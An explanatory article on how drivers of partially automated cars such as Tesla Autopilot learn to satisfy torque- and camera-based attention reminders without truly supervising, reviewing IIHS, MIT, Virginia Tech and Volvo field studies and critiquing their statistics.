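# How drivers learn to game attention reminders in partially automated cars

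## How does a partially automated car check that its driver is paying attention?

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, for long stretches, while the driver supervises constantly. It combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a set distance from any vehicle ahead. Lane centering makes continuous small steering corrections to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Ford sells the combination as BlueCruise, Nissan as ProPILOT Assist and Tesla as Autopilot. Most automakers now offer it on at least some models, according to *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that rates cars and studies crashes.

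SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the person does everything, to Level 5, where the machine can drive anywhere. Adaptive cruise control or lane centering alone counts as Level 1. The two together make Level 2, the formal name for partial automation. At Level 2 the person is still the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reprints SAE's wording for the public, which says you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) summarizes Level 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person only has to be ready to take over when asked.

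The driver has to watch both the road and how the car is responding to it, and step in when the system meets something it cannot handle, which can be as ordinary as a hill or a curve. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot failed to detect the lane markings properly at an exit ramp and hit a highway divider. The driver, who died, was playing a game on his phone, according to IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020). Federal investigators blamed the system's limits, the driver's overreliance on it and his distraction.

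### Why supervising is hard

The problem of keeping people attentive while they supervise automation predates partially automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator is left watching for rare failures, a job that people do badly and that she called "very boring but very responsible". Drawing on laboratory studies from around 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

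Her second point is about taking over control. Plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take control quickly without that feel acts on minimal information. A driver needs less time than a plant operator because a road is much easier to read at a glance than a chemical plant, but the driver may have only a few seconds.

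When people monitor something for a long time, they gradually respond more slowly and miss more, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, looked for this effect in a simulated partially automated drive. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute driving video and had to respond whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. As the drive went on, they detected fewer of these hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected.

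Two families of theory explain the decrement. Underload theories attribute it to monotony, which lowers arousal and lets thoughts drift, so some extra stimulation should help. Overload theories hold that sustained watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, so any extra task should make the decrement worse. Mishler and Chen tested these predictions by interrupting some participants with spoken questions. General-knowledge questions reduced the decline, but questions about the road scene, which drew on the same visual attention as the hazard task, did not. Mishler and Chen concluded that both mechanisms were at work.

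The participants were mostly students of about 20 who watched a monitor and faced no risk of a crash, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real cars. The experiment still suggests that a bored supervisor's urge to do something else isn't simply irresponsible. The problem is the kind of secondary task (anything the driver does besides driving and supervising) that drivers choose. An occasional spoken question leaves the eyes free, but handling a phone is a visual-manual task, which means it takes the hands and usually the eyes as well.

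A more reliable system makes all this worse, because less happens that rewards attention. IIHS reported in 2020 that as automation improves, drivers blink longer and more often, a sign of fatigue, and their minds wander more. Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist behind much of the research on these systems, said in a 2022 IIHS article that minds can still wander even when drivers understand the limits of the technology. On real roads, Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with partial automation as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. In this literature, disengagement means that the driver withdraws from supervising, for example by taking their hands off the wheel, looking away from the road or doing a secondary task. It does not mean switching the automation off.

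### Torque, touch and cameras

Since drivers drift, most cars with partial automation have some means of noticing it. Manufacturers use three kinds of sensor.

Torque sensing is the crudest method. A sensor in the steering system measures small turning forces, and the software treats these as evidence that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Holding the wheel perfectly still produces no signal, which leads to many false alarms. In a month-long study of Tesla drivers, about half the reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The system can also easily mistake a nudge from a knee for a hand.

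Capacitive touch sensors can detect a motionless hand because they sense contact with the steering wheel rim electrically. But they detect only contact, so a driver can pass the check with the left hand resting on the wheel while typing with the right.

A camera aimed at the driver's face can track the direction of the head or, in better systems, the eyes. This comes closer to what matters, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't see a hazard on it. Cameras also make hands-free designs possible. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and alerts them when they look away for too long. But a camera that tracks only the head can miss a driver looking at a phone in the lap, and even one that tracks the eyes can miss that the driver's hands are full. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to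 do* (2024) reports that Ford's systems reacted at once when engineers covered the driver's face or the camera lens, but failed to detect a phone-sized foam block in the driver's hands.

Nothing on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, and a car can at best infer engagement from behaviour (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). A driver with both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road may still be thinking about something else. Combining sensors makes the inference more reliable, which is why IIHS recommends using several at once.

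### From a silent icon to a lockout

When the expected signal is missing, the car issues an attention reminder, an alert telling the driver to hold or move the wheel or to look at the road. Reminders come in a fairly standard sequence, though the details differ by brand.

When a driver lets go of the wheel to answer a message, the sensor stops registering her hands and a timer starts. If the timer reaches its limit, an icon or a line of text appears on the display, often with no sound. If she puts a hand back on the wheel, the reminder disappears, and the timer starts from zero the next time the signal stops. If she keeps her hands off the wheel, the car adds a chime or a vibration, and the visual message grows larger, changes colour or flashes faster. This step from a mild reminder to more urgent ones is called escalation.

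If she still does nothing, some cars pulse the brakes as a warning. Some then slow to a crawl or stop, usually with lane centering still on to keep the car in its lane, and some place an emergency call. Taking back control cancels the procedure in most systems, but by then she may be locked out of the automation for a set time or for the rest of the trip. Autopilot's procedure, for instance, has four phases and ends in a lockout for the rest of the drive.

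The timing of alerts determines how long a driver can look away without consequence. In its ratings, IIHS asks for two kinds of alert, such as sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds of disengagement, a third kind or the start of a slowdown before 20 seconds, and a slowdown by 35 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 1,000 feet in 10 seconds and roughly two-thirds of a mile in 35. When an IIHS test driver looked away from the road with both hands on the foam block, the Teammate system on a Lexus LS began sound and visual alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven of the 14 systems in that first round of tests took more than 15 seconds to produce two kinds of alert together, and three never took any emergency action. Many systems change the timing according to the road and what the driver is doing.

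Designers start with a silent icon, even though a distracted driver is the least likely to see it, because they want to avoid annoying people or startling a driver into swerving or braking hard, according to Mueller and her co-researchers. Torque sensing adds another reason. If half the first reminders go to people who already have a hand on the wheel, a siren would often go off for drivers who are following the instructions. A visual message is enough for someone who is looking ahead and has only held the wheel too still, but it does little for someone looking elsewhere, so later stages add alerts that the driver can hear or feel. IIHS recommended a five-step sequence of this kind in 2020, with each step more insistent than the last. *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021) set out design recommendations in a journal.

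Because the first reminder is gentle, it deters hardly anyone. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying and the emergency stages far more unpleasant. A driver can wait for the icon and then touch the wheel with almost no penalty, but waiting for the lockout means losing the system for the rest of the journey.

### Proxy and target

The car measures wheel movement or the direction of gaze as a proxy for the designers' target, a driver who is following events on the road and is ready to act. The two usually go together, since attentive drivers tend to hold the wheel and look ahead, but one can occur without the other. Bainbridge's paper has an early example. Plant managers who wanted operators to watch a steady process would require them to keep a written log of the readings, but she remarked that people can write numbers down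 without noticing what they are.

Each reminder shows the driver which action makes it stop. David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said that people who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

Gaming is learned behaviour that satisfies the car's attention check without the attention the check is meant to ensure, whether or not the driver intends to cheat. A driver who clamps a weight to the rim to fool a torque sensor intends to cheat. Another driver, after some weeks of commuting, may tug the wheel whenever the icon flashes and go on eating, without thinking about it. Neither is supervising the car, and the sensor reading is much the same. The definition leaves out intent partly because researchers can film hands and eyes but not motives. A driver who nudges the wheel and then looks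 back at the road is not gaming the check, because the reminder has worked. Gaming resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded or punished for it, though how well the law fits depends on what exactly drivers learn.

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues reported on 14 people new to partial automation who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. For every 1,000 miles on Autopilot, drivers received 26% more initial reminders in the fourth week than in the first, but 64% fewer escalated ones. Over the same period, drivers spent more of the seconds around the initial reminders with both hands off the wheel, looking away from the road and doing other things.

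## What did drivers do during a month with Tesla Autopilot's reminders?

The 14 drivers got their cars from a research fleet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which lends ordinary production cars to volunteers to use as their own for a month. Mueller and colleagues published the study in *Transportation Research Part F* in May 2025. The abstract gives the same sample, car model (2020 Model 3) and number of lockouts (16) as their September 2024 preprint, which has the detailed figures.

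Twelve of the 14 were men, and their ages ran from 25 to 58. When the car arrived, each driver had half an hour of instruction with it parked and then an hour of training on the road. Over the month the group drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about 276 each. That average hides a lot. The standard deviation was 381, larger than the mean, which can only happen if a few drivers received far more alerts than the rest. (The preprint also gives the mean distance as 653 Autopilot miles per driver, although 12,161 miles shared among 14 people comes to 869.)

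Cameras filmed the driver's face, the seat area, the display and the road ahead. Trained annotators went through the video frame by frame, from 10 seconds before each alert sequence to 10 seconds after it ended. They noted where the driver was looking, how many hands were touching the wheel and whether the driver was doing something else. Any touch counted as a hand on the wheel, even if the hand only rested there and could hardly have steered. The annotators did not code the driving between these windows, so the study has no data on drivers' hands or eyes for the rest of the month.

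### Autopilot's sequence, from A1 to A4

At the time, Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel only by sensing torque. The Model 3 has a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring.

Mueller and colleagues label the four phases of the alert sequence A1 to A4. In A1, which is silent, a small icon of two grey hands on a wheel appears at the bottom of the display, a blue light flashes at the top, and the display shows the text "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel". In A2 the hands turn red, the light flashes faster and the car sounds one short tone. In A3 the car sounds two short tones. In A4 a large red icon appears in the centre of the display, the tone becomes continuous, the car slows down, and the display shows a message that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive. The message reappears if the driver tries to switch Autopilot back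 on.

All of this appears on a tablet-like touchscreen beside the steering wheel. It is the car's only display, so it also shows the speed, the map and the music.

A1 could last up to about 15 seconds before Autopilot moved on, and A2 up to about 10. Autopilot adjusted the timing to the road and to what the driver was doing, by rules that automakers don't disclose. In three cases it went straight from A1 to A4. Because there was no single interval to memorize, it is harder to say what a driver who learned "the timing" would have learned.

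Drivers could stop the sequence by moving the steering wheel, turning one of the scroll wheels mounted on it, or pressing the turn-signal or gear stalk. They nudged the wheel in 66% of cases, used a scroll wheel in 14% and pressed a stalk in under 1%. In the remaining 19%, annotators could not tell what had stopped the alert. In 126 cases, drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands. The scroll wheels normally change the set speed and following distance, but Autopilot also treated a flick of the thumb on one of them, like torque on the steering wheel, as evidence that the driver's hands were on the wheel.

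None of these responses involves looking at the road, and the on-screen text does not mention it either. IIHS president David Harkey made his remark about training people to nudge the wheel when the institute announced the results. Autopilot's on-screen text literally gave drivers that instruction.

### More first reminders, fewer escalated ones

Of the 3,858 alerts, 98% never went beyond A1. Mueller and colleagues compared these first reminders with the 72 sequences that escalated to A2 or further. The table gives the raw counts and the rates they estimated with a statistical model.

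| Week | First reminders | First reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated alerts | Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The 26% rise in first reminders and the 64% fall in escalated alerts are changes in rates. The preprint also reports raw counts, in which first reminders rose 39% and escalated alerts fell 76%. The rates are the better measure because someone who drives further on Autopilot will get more reminders even if their behavior doesn't change.

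The count of first reminders rose 39% and the rate rose 26%, which implies that drivers covered about 10% more Autopilot miles in week 4 than in week 1. Extra mileage can't explain the gap between count and rate for escalated alerts, because more miles should make the rate fall further than the count, and it fell less. That gap probably arises because the model gives each driver a personal baseline. If the few people most prone to escalation used Autopilot less in the last week, the total would drop sharply even though no individual's rate had changed that much. Mueller and colleagues don't report mileage by driver and week, so this is a guess. But the 72 escalated alerts in 12,161 miles amount to 5.9 per 1,000 miles, which is higher than the model's estimate for any of the four weeks. This fits the guess, since the model describes a typical driver and a few untypical ones would pull up the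 total.

The evidence that first reminders increased is fairly strong. The confidence interval for the increase is 15% to 38%, and the increase had appeared by week 3. The evidence that escalated alerts decreased is much weaker, because it compares 38 events with nine. The confidence interval for the decrease is 23% to 83%, and neither week 2 nor week 3 differs from week 1 by more than chance could explain. Escalated alerts fell by fewer than three per 1,000 miles, while first reminders rose by 69.

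Drivers seem to have learned to use the first reminder, an icon of grey hands, as a cue. They let go of the wheel, waited for the icon to appear, and then touched the wheel, which saved them from keeping track of the time themselves. At 65 miles per hour, a typical driver saw the icon about every three and a half minutes in the first week and a little under every three minutes in the last. If many drivers had learned to avoid it by tugging the wheel from time to time before it appeared, it would have become rarer.

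The durations don't really support IIHS's summary that many drivers "quickly mastered the timing interval" of the reminders and so kept them from escalating. Autopilot allowed up to 15 seconds in A1, but drivers cleared the average first reminder in about three. If they had been using all the time allowed, these alerts would have grown longer over the month, but they grew slightly shorter. In the sequences that escalated, A1 lasted 13 seconds on average, close to the limit. Drivers generally either dealt with the icon at once or left it alone until the car began to make a noise. They could keep an alert from escalating by glancing at the screen and tugging the wheel, without learning the interval.

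### Hands on the wheel, and off again

False alarms from torque sensing, in which the driver already had a hand on the wheel, made up 52% of first reminders (1,600 of the 3,082 in which annotators could see the driver's hands). Their share fell from 80% in week 1 to 43% in week 4.

In the study's first week, drivers who got a reminder usually had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla asks, but were holding it too still. By the fourth week, drivers who got one had usually let go.

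Multiplying these shares by the rates gives an estimate of how each kind of reminder changed. Reminders to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 per 1,000 miles to about 140, while reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to about 190. The 26% rise in first reminders is the net result of these two much larger changes. Drivers presumably learned to hold the wheel in a way that the sensor could register, but they also let go of it far more often. These figures are approximate, partly because annotators couldn't code hand position in nearly a fifth of the events.

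In the study's windows around first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between week 1 and week 4. Time with one hand on the wheel fell by 26 points and time with two hands by 7. Some of this change would have happened even if drivers had spent no more time hands-free over the month as a whole, because false alarms, which went to drivers with a hand on the wheel, became rarer and made up less of the sample. This effect probably explains only part of the rise, because reminders to drivers with both hands off seem to have more than tripled per mile.

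The abstract also states that people learned to respond more quickly to alerts, a claim based on how long the alerts lasted. The average first reminder shortened from 3.45 seconds in week 1 to 3.08 in week 4, with all of the improvement in place by week 2. But Mueller and colleagues also measured how long drivers whose hands were off the wheel took to put one back on it, and that time did not improve, at 2.77 seconds in the first week and 2.81 in the last.

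The alerts got shorter even though drivers' hands reached the wheel no sooner. One plausible explanation is that drivers got better at satisfying the sensor. The alert ends when the wheel turns, and a new owner may touch the wheel, see that the icon is still there, and only then work out that it takes a slight tug. After a week, they may do both in one movement. The change in which drivers were receiving reminders could also have contributed. Mueller and colleagues tested neither explanation. Either way, drivers did not become quicker to notice the reminder or readier to take hold of the wheel, which is what most people would understand by a faster response.

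Drivers became quicker to let go of the wheel after a reminder. In 37% of the windows, they took both hands off during the 10 seconds after the alert ended, on average 1.6 seconds after it stopped. By week 4 they let go 1.09 seconds sooner than in week 1 (confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6 seconds). This is the closest the study comes to observing gaming directly. The driver gives the sensor the input it needs, sees the icon disappear and then lets go, sooner with practice.

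Still, the reminders got drivers to keep their hands on the wheel slightly more. Drivers had no hands on the wheel 48% of the time in the 10 seconds before a first reminder, 40% during it and 35% in the 10 seconds afterwards. The annotations ended there, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted longer.

### Eyes and phones

Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the 10 seconds before a first reminder, 56% during it, and 74% after it ended. During the reminder, the share of time they spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32% because they were reading the message there.

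An increase of about 20 percentage points in the share of time spent looking away during a three-second alert is only about 0.6 seconds. But the reminder is meant to bring attention back to driving, and for drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and their eyes on the road, its most noticeable effect may have been to make them look away. Over 1,000 miles in week 4, that would have happened more than 300 times.

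Near first reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking off the road in week 4 than in week 1. In the coding scheme, "off the road" means only looking down or over the shoulder, and the display is a separate category. Glances at the display fell by 8 points over the same period. Since the road, the display and these off-road areas made up nearly all glances, the share of time that drivers spent watching the road near first reminders can hardly have changed. When they looked away, they looked less at Tesla's screen and more at other things, presumably including phones in their laps. Part of this shift is the novelty wearing off, since a new owner has reasons to study an unfamiliar screen in the first week.

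The shift could still be harmful, because someone glancing at the display may be checking what Autopilot is doing, while someone looking down at a phone isn't. But the study contains no good evidence that drivers watched the road less as the month went on. Annotators also couldn't code glances in 1,229 of the 3,786 first reminders, about a third, mostly for everyday reasons such as darkness and sunglasses. Mueller and colleagues got much the same results when they included the incomplete windows, which is reassuring about the windows they could partly see but is little evidence about the ones in the dark.

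The share of time around first reminders that drivers spent on tasks unrelated to driving was 9 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Over the whole month, 55% of the windows that annotators could code contained at least one such task, and 46% contained a visual-manual task, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. These figures could overstate or understate distraction. Annotators counted talking to a passenger as a non-driving task, although it leaves the hands and eyes free. They counted browsing music on the touchscreen as driving-related because they couldn't tell from the video whether someone was choosing a song or checking the map.

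Drivers mostly continued their non-driving tasks through the reminders. They spent an estimated 26% of the time on these tasks in the 10 seconds before a first reminder and 23% in the 10 seconds after. For escalated alerts, which come with sound, the figures were 49% before and 47% after, a difference well within chance. These averages point to minimal compliance, with some drivers moving their hands in response to the alerts but continuing tasks such as phone calls and eating almost as much as before.

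The average combines windows from attentive drivers who had held the wheel too still with windows from inattentive drivers who had let go, and the attentive drivers had nothing to put down. One driver who dropped the phone at every reminder and another who never did could together produce the same 3-point change. Separate results for attentive and inattentive drivers would show how often a reminder brought a disengaged driver back, but Mueller and colleagues don't report them.

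### The 16 lockouts

Mueller and colleagues expected few lockouts, if any, but counted 16, each on a separate drive. One driver had 12 of them, another had two, and two others had one each, so 10 of the 14 drivers never reached A4.

Nine of the lockouts fell in the first week and only one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and withdrawing the automation effectively deters people who are prone to misuse it. That may well be right, and it fits the earlier survey of what regular users dislike, but the evidence in this study is weak. One person accounts for most of the decline, and there was no comparison group driving the same car without the lockout feature. Escalated alerts of all kinds were becoming rarer at the same time, and a driver who had merely worked out what the grey hands meant would also have stopped being locked out.

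It's also unclear what these drivers were doing. Annotators could code the hands in only nine of the 16 lockouts. In eight of those nine, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first alert began, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a locked-out driver with both hands on a phone. The same was true of 31 of 46 escalated alerts in general. Some of these drivers may have believed they were complying, since a person who feels the wheel under their fingers has little reason to look for a silent icon. But that can't fully explain the lockouts, because the car was also sounding tones before and during them. Annotators could see the eyes in only five of the 16 cases, too few to settle what the drivers were doing.

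Some of the drivers seem not to have understood the lockout. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. Either they hadn't read the message or they didn't believe it. Mueller and colleagues think lockouts are hard to explain in a visual display, and note that many owners misunderstand them even when their own car has one.

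Mueller and colleagues also modelled how drivers' behaviour related to whether a reminder escalated. The odds of escalation were about 15% lower for every additional 10 percentage points of time with both hands on the wheel, and about 9% higher for every additional 10 points of time on non-driving tasks. Where drivers looked made no detectable difference, but with only 30 escalated alerts, the model would probably have detected only a large effect.

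### What happened between the reminders

The paper's title, *Finding windows of opportunity*, suggests that drivers learned when they could get away with a secondary task and fitted it in between alerts. This may be true, but no one observed what drivers did during those periods.

The annotators saw roughly a seventh of the driving at most. At an assumed average of 65 miles per hour, 12,161 miles is about 187 hours. The coded video for each alert sequence covers the alert itself, usually about three seconds, plus 20 seconds around it. For 3,858 alerts this adds up to about 25 hours, a little under a seventh of the total. The real share is smaller because some windows overlapped and some of the video was unusable, and for eye glances it is closer to a tenth. If the average speed was below 65, all of these shares are smaller still.

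Because the data window opens 10 seconds before the alert, it also can't show when a task began if the task was already under way. A driver who picked up a phone 40 seconds before the alert looks the same in the data as one who picked it up 11 seconds before. Mueller and colleagues say drivers learned to replace long spells of disengagement with briefer, more frequent ones. The increase in frequency is well supported, at least for spells that ended in a reminder. The brevity is inferred from the alerts, which became shorter and escalated less often, but an alert's length measures how quickly the driver answered it, not how long she had been disengaged beforehand.

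The sample would also miss the drivers most skilled at avoiding reminders, because the annotators coded only moments when Autopilot had issued one. A driver who learned to tug the wheel every minute or so while watching a film would have received no reminders, so the data would not show her behavior. The rise in first reminders suggests that this was not the common pattern, but it doesn't rule out that somebody did it.

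The study also didn't compare Autopilot's reminders with other kinds of reminder or with none. People tend to relax with partial automation as they get used to it, as the Volvo drivers in the same MIT research programme did, so hands-off driving might have increased under almost any reminder. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car and an unfamiliar system at the same time, and the study can't separate the two effects. Tesla's software changed as well, with 12 versions in use across the fleet. Updates are unlikely to have caused a week-to-week trend, because the version numbers span 2021 and 2022 and each driver had the car for only a month, but Mueller and colleagues did not check.

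Pnina Gershon, one of the co-authors, has since described the finding more cautiously than the title does. In *Human-aware automation* (2026), she wrote that drivers "seem to learn" a system's boundaries and the sequence of its safeguards, and that they get better at spotting brief windows for other activities. In the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), she calls the habit a "check behavior", a brief action that passes the car's test without fully restoring attention. Her example for cars that monitor the steering wheel is a driver who touches it for a moment and goes back to driving hands-free. The Model 3 drivers took their hands off the wheel a second sooner in week 4, which fits this description well.

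People further from the research tend to leave out its caveats. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, opened a March 2026 meeting on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, she called the results of a joint IIHS and MIT study "extremely concerning" and said that drivers learn the safeguard sequences and find windows of opportunity. Wu (2026), in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, identifies this as the Autopilot study. Homendy's summary follows the abstract closely, but it doesn't mention that the study had 14 drivers, all using one model of car, or that the windows of opportunity are an inference.

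Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at drivers' behaviour only around the alerts and for only a month, and that they don't know whether it had settled by week 4. When they released the preprint, researchers in the same MIT programme were already following Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods to find out.

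## Do other cars and earlier experiments show the same learning?

The idea that drivers learn how long a car will wait before reminding them predates the Autopilot study. Mueller and colleagues cite *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (Atwood, Guo and Blanco, 2019) for the observation that people can develop "internal timers" after fairly brief exposure. An internal timer is a learned sense of how much time passes between letting go of the wheel and the first alert.

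The Autopilot drivers didn't need an internal timer because they could let go, wait for the icon and tug the wheel, a habit that works even if the interval changes every time. A driver with an internal timer would put a hand back just before the icon was due. Her hands-off spells would mostly last slightly less than the interval, and she would see fewer reminders as the weeks went by. To tell the two habits apart, researchers have to record when the driver lets go as well as when the car reacts, and follow the same people long enough to see a change.

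### 120 drivers around Washington, DC

Mueller and colleagues mention internal timers in one sentence and give no figures. Atwood and Blanco also worked on a much larger project at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) described in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a report for NHTSA. The project is useful for studying learned timing because the cars came from five makers and the researchers examined hundreds of alerts.

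Between September 2016 and December 2017 the team lent each of 120 people an Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes E350, Tesla Model S or Volvo XC90 for four weeks. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with steering and speed control both switched on. Cameras ran throughout, but staff coded only 15-second clips, and 1,295 of these, about five and a half hours of video, showed driving with both features on. At 60 miles per hour the drivers would have spent nearly 1,200 hours in that mode, so the clips cover roughly half of one percent of it.

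Russell and colleagues counted an alert only once the car added a sound to its visual message, and they called the earlier, silent stage a prompt. Their 449 alerts therefore correspond to Autopilot's escalated alerts. That is about four per driver over the month, compared with about five in the Autopilot study, but the team capped the number it took from any one driver, so the real total may have been higher. The driver already had a hand on the wheel in 331 of the 449 cases. Drivers of the Infiniti had no interval to learn, because its alert was a lane departure warning.

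The Mercedes, the Tesla and the Volvo all showed a silent prompt before the sound, and drivers left 108 of 129 prompts (84%) unanswered. This is weak evidence that drivers had learned to wait for the sound, because the researchers found the prompts by working backwards from alerts that had already sounded. If a driver saw the prompt and tugged the wheel in time, no alert followed and the prompt was not counted. This method would produce a high figure whatever drivers had learned, and it leaves out the drivers who were best at clearing prompts.

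In 118 cases the alert sounded while the driver's hands were off the wheel. Drivers reacted within five seconds in 95 of these, after 0.94 seconds on average, usually by reaching for the wheel. In 83 cases they had a hand back on the wheel within five seconds, after 1.79 seconds on average. Reaction times did not change significantly from week to week. The time to put a hand back fell by about 10%, but this trend disappears without four alerts from the first week. The Autopilot drivers, by contrast, cleared their first reminders a little faster after the first week.

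Those four alerts came from four different drivers who let the alert run on purpose. Russell and colleagues reviewed them alongside two similar cases. All six happened within the driver's first seven days with the car, in clear daylight, with the driver looking ahead. Four drivers kept their hands hovering near the wheel, and two had theirs in their laps. In episodes like these, the driver was often explaining the system to a passenger. Russell and colleagues inferred that the drivers were testing how long the alert would last and how well the car could steer. They thought this testing might even be useful, since drivers found out the system's limits for themselves.

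These six cases are the project's closest evidence of an internal timer. They fit the claim about brief exposure, because curious drivers had run their experiments within a week. But letting an alert run could teach them how long it lasts, not how long the car waits before starting it. They were also watching the road at the time, so they weren't gaming anything. Russell and colleagues did not trace what these drivers did with the knowledge later in the month.

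Nothing else in the data suggests that drivers grew more disengaged. They were doing a secondary task, which could be as simple as talking to a passenger, in about 60% of the clips with both features on and 66% of the clips with both off. Neither the relationship between the level of automation and the odds of doing such a task nor the probability that a driver was doing one just before an alert changed significantly over the four weeks. Drivers had both hands off the wheel in only 45 of the 1,295 clips, and coders saw nobody using an object to fool the sensor. In questionnaires at the end, drivers tended to agree that they could rely on the automated steering while doing something else, but they did secondary tasks no more often with the automation on than with it off.

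Several things could explain why these 120 drivers showed much less learning than the 14 in a Tesla Model 3. The most important is probably that the 120 drove cars from 2015 to 2017, some of which steered only when the car approached a lane line. All of these cars needed frequent intervention, which left drivers less room to relax. The drivers were also careful. The team excluded anyone with a suspended licence in the past seven years or more than two violations in the past three, and told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

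The method could also have missed a real change. Twelve clips per driver is three minutes of automated driving in a month, too little to catch a habit that occurs a few times an hour. Russell and colleagues also pooled the five models, which could have hidden a change among the roughly two dozen Tesla drivers.

Mueller and colleagues cite another early experiment, by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), on a closed track. Some participants disengaged for long enough to set off last-resort measures like those that end Autopilot's sequence, which means that ordinary alerts don't regain every driver's attention. This is evidence against learned timing, because a driver with a good sense of when the alerts come would never reach the last stage.

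### Three groups of Volvo drivers

The Autopilot annotators watched only the seconds around each reminder. In the Volvo trial, reported in *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) coded drivers' behaviour once a second through all the usable video from limited-access roads at more than 25 miles per hour, a total of 139 hours and about 8,600 miles. Their data can therefore show how much of their automated driving people spent on other things. But they did not measure behaviour against the reminders, so their data can't show whether anyone fitted a task into the gap between two reminders.

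The 29 participants, all from the Boston area, each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system, like Autopilot, expected the driver to hold the wheel and checked with a torque sensor. Volvo dealers made two unrequested software updates during the trial, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups by software version. The ten people in group A drove with the original software. Before the ten in group B started, an update changed the steering support. A researcher who then drove a familiar 60-mile route found that the support stayed on through tunnels and sharp curves where it used to drop out. Before the nine in group C started, another update strengthened the reminder, which now showed two hands on a steering wheel and turned from orange to red, with a warning sound that repeated and then pulsed.

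The table compares the first two weeks with the last two. Visual-manual tasks here include holding or using a phone, working the car's controls, eating, drinking and grooming.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist on, all drivers together | 1.6 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 18.0 → 7.9 |
| Share of Pilot Assist time with a visual-manual task | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
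| Share of manual driving time with a visual-manual task | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off the wheel | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

The share of Pilot Assist time that drivers spent on other tasks more than tripled in groups A and B, but both groups used the system for little time. Group B's ten drivers used it for a combined total of about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so their 24.7% is about nine minutes. Nearly all of that was eating, drinking, grooming and the like, while their use of phones and screens fell. A few people eating breakfast could account for the result. Group A's 18.8% is about 11 minutes out of an hour, and the confidence interval for its increase just includes no change (odds ratio 3.28, interval 0.96 to 11.2).

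Who kept using the system also matters. Both groups used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the trial, and Reagan and colleagues note that some drivers tried it cautiously and then gave it up. If cautious drivers stopped using it and relaxed ones continued, the share of time spent on tasks would rise even if no driver's behavior changed.

Group A also supplied the first Volvo result. In 2020, IIHS announced that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. IIHS later found errors in the video coding, and after researchers recoded all the S90 footage, it raised the figure to more than three times. The corrected article also states that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. IIHS appears to have used the wrong baseline for that number, because the 2024 analysis gives about the same figure for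 Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with the first two weeks of Pilot Assist, the odds were about ten times as high. Drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel in either baseline.

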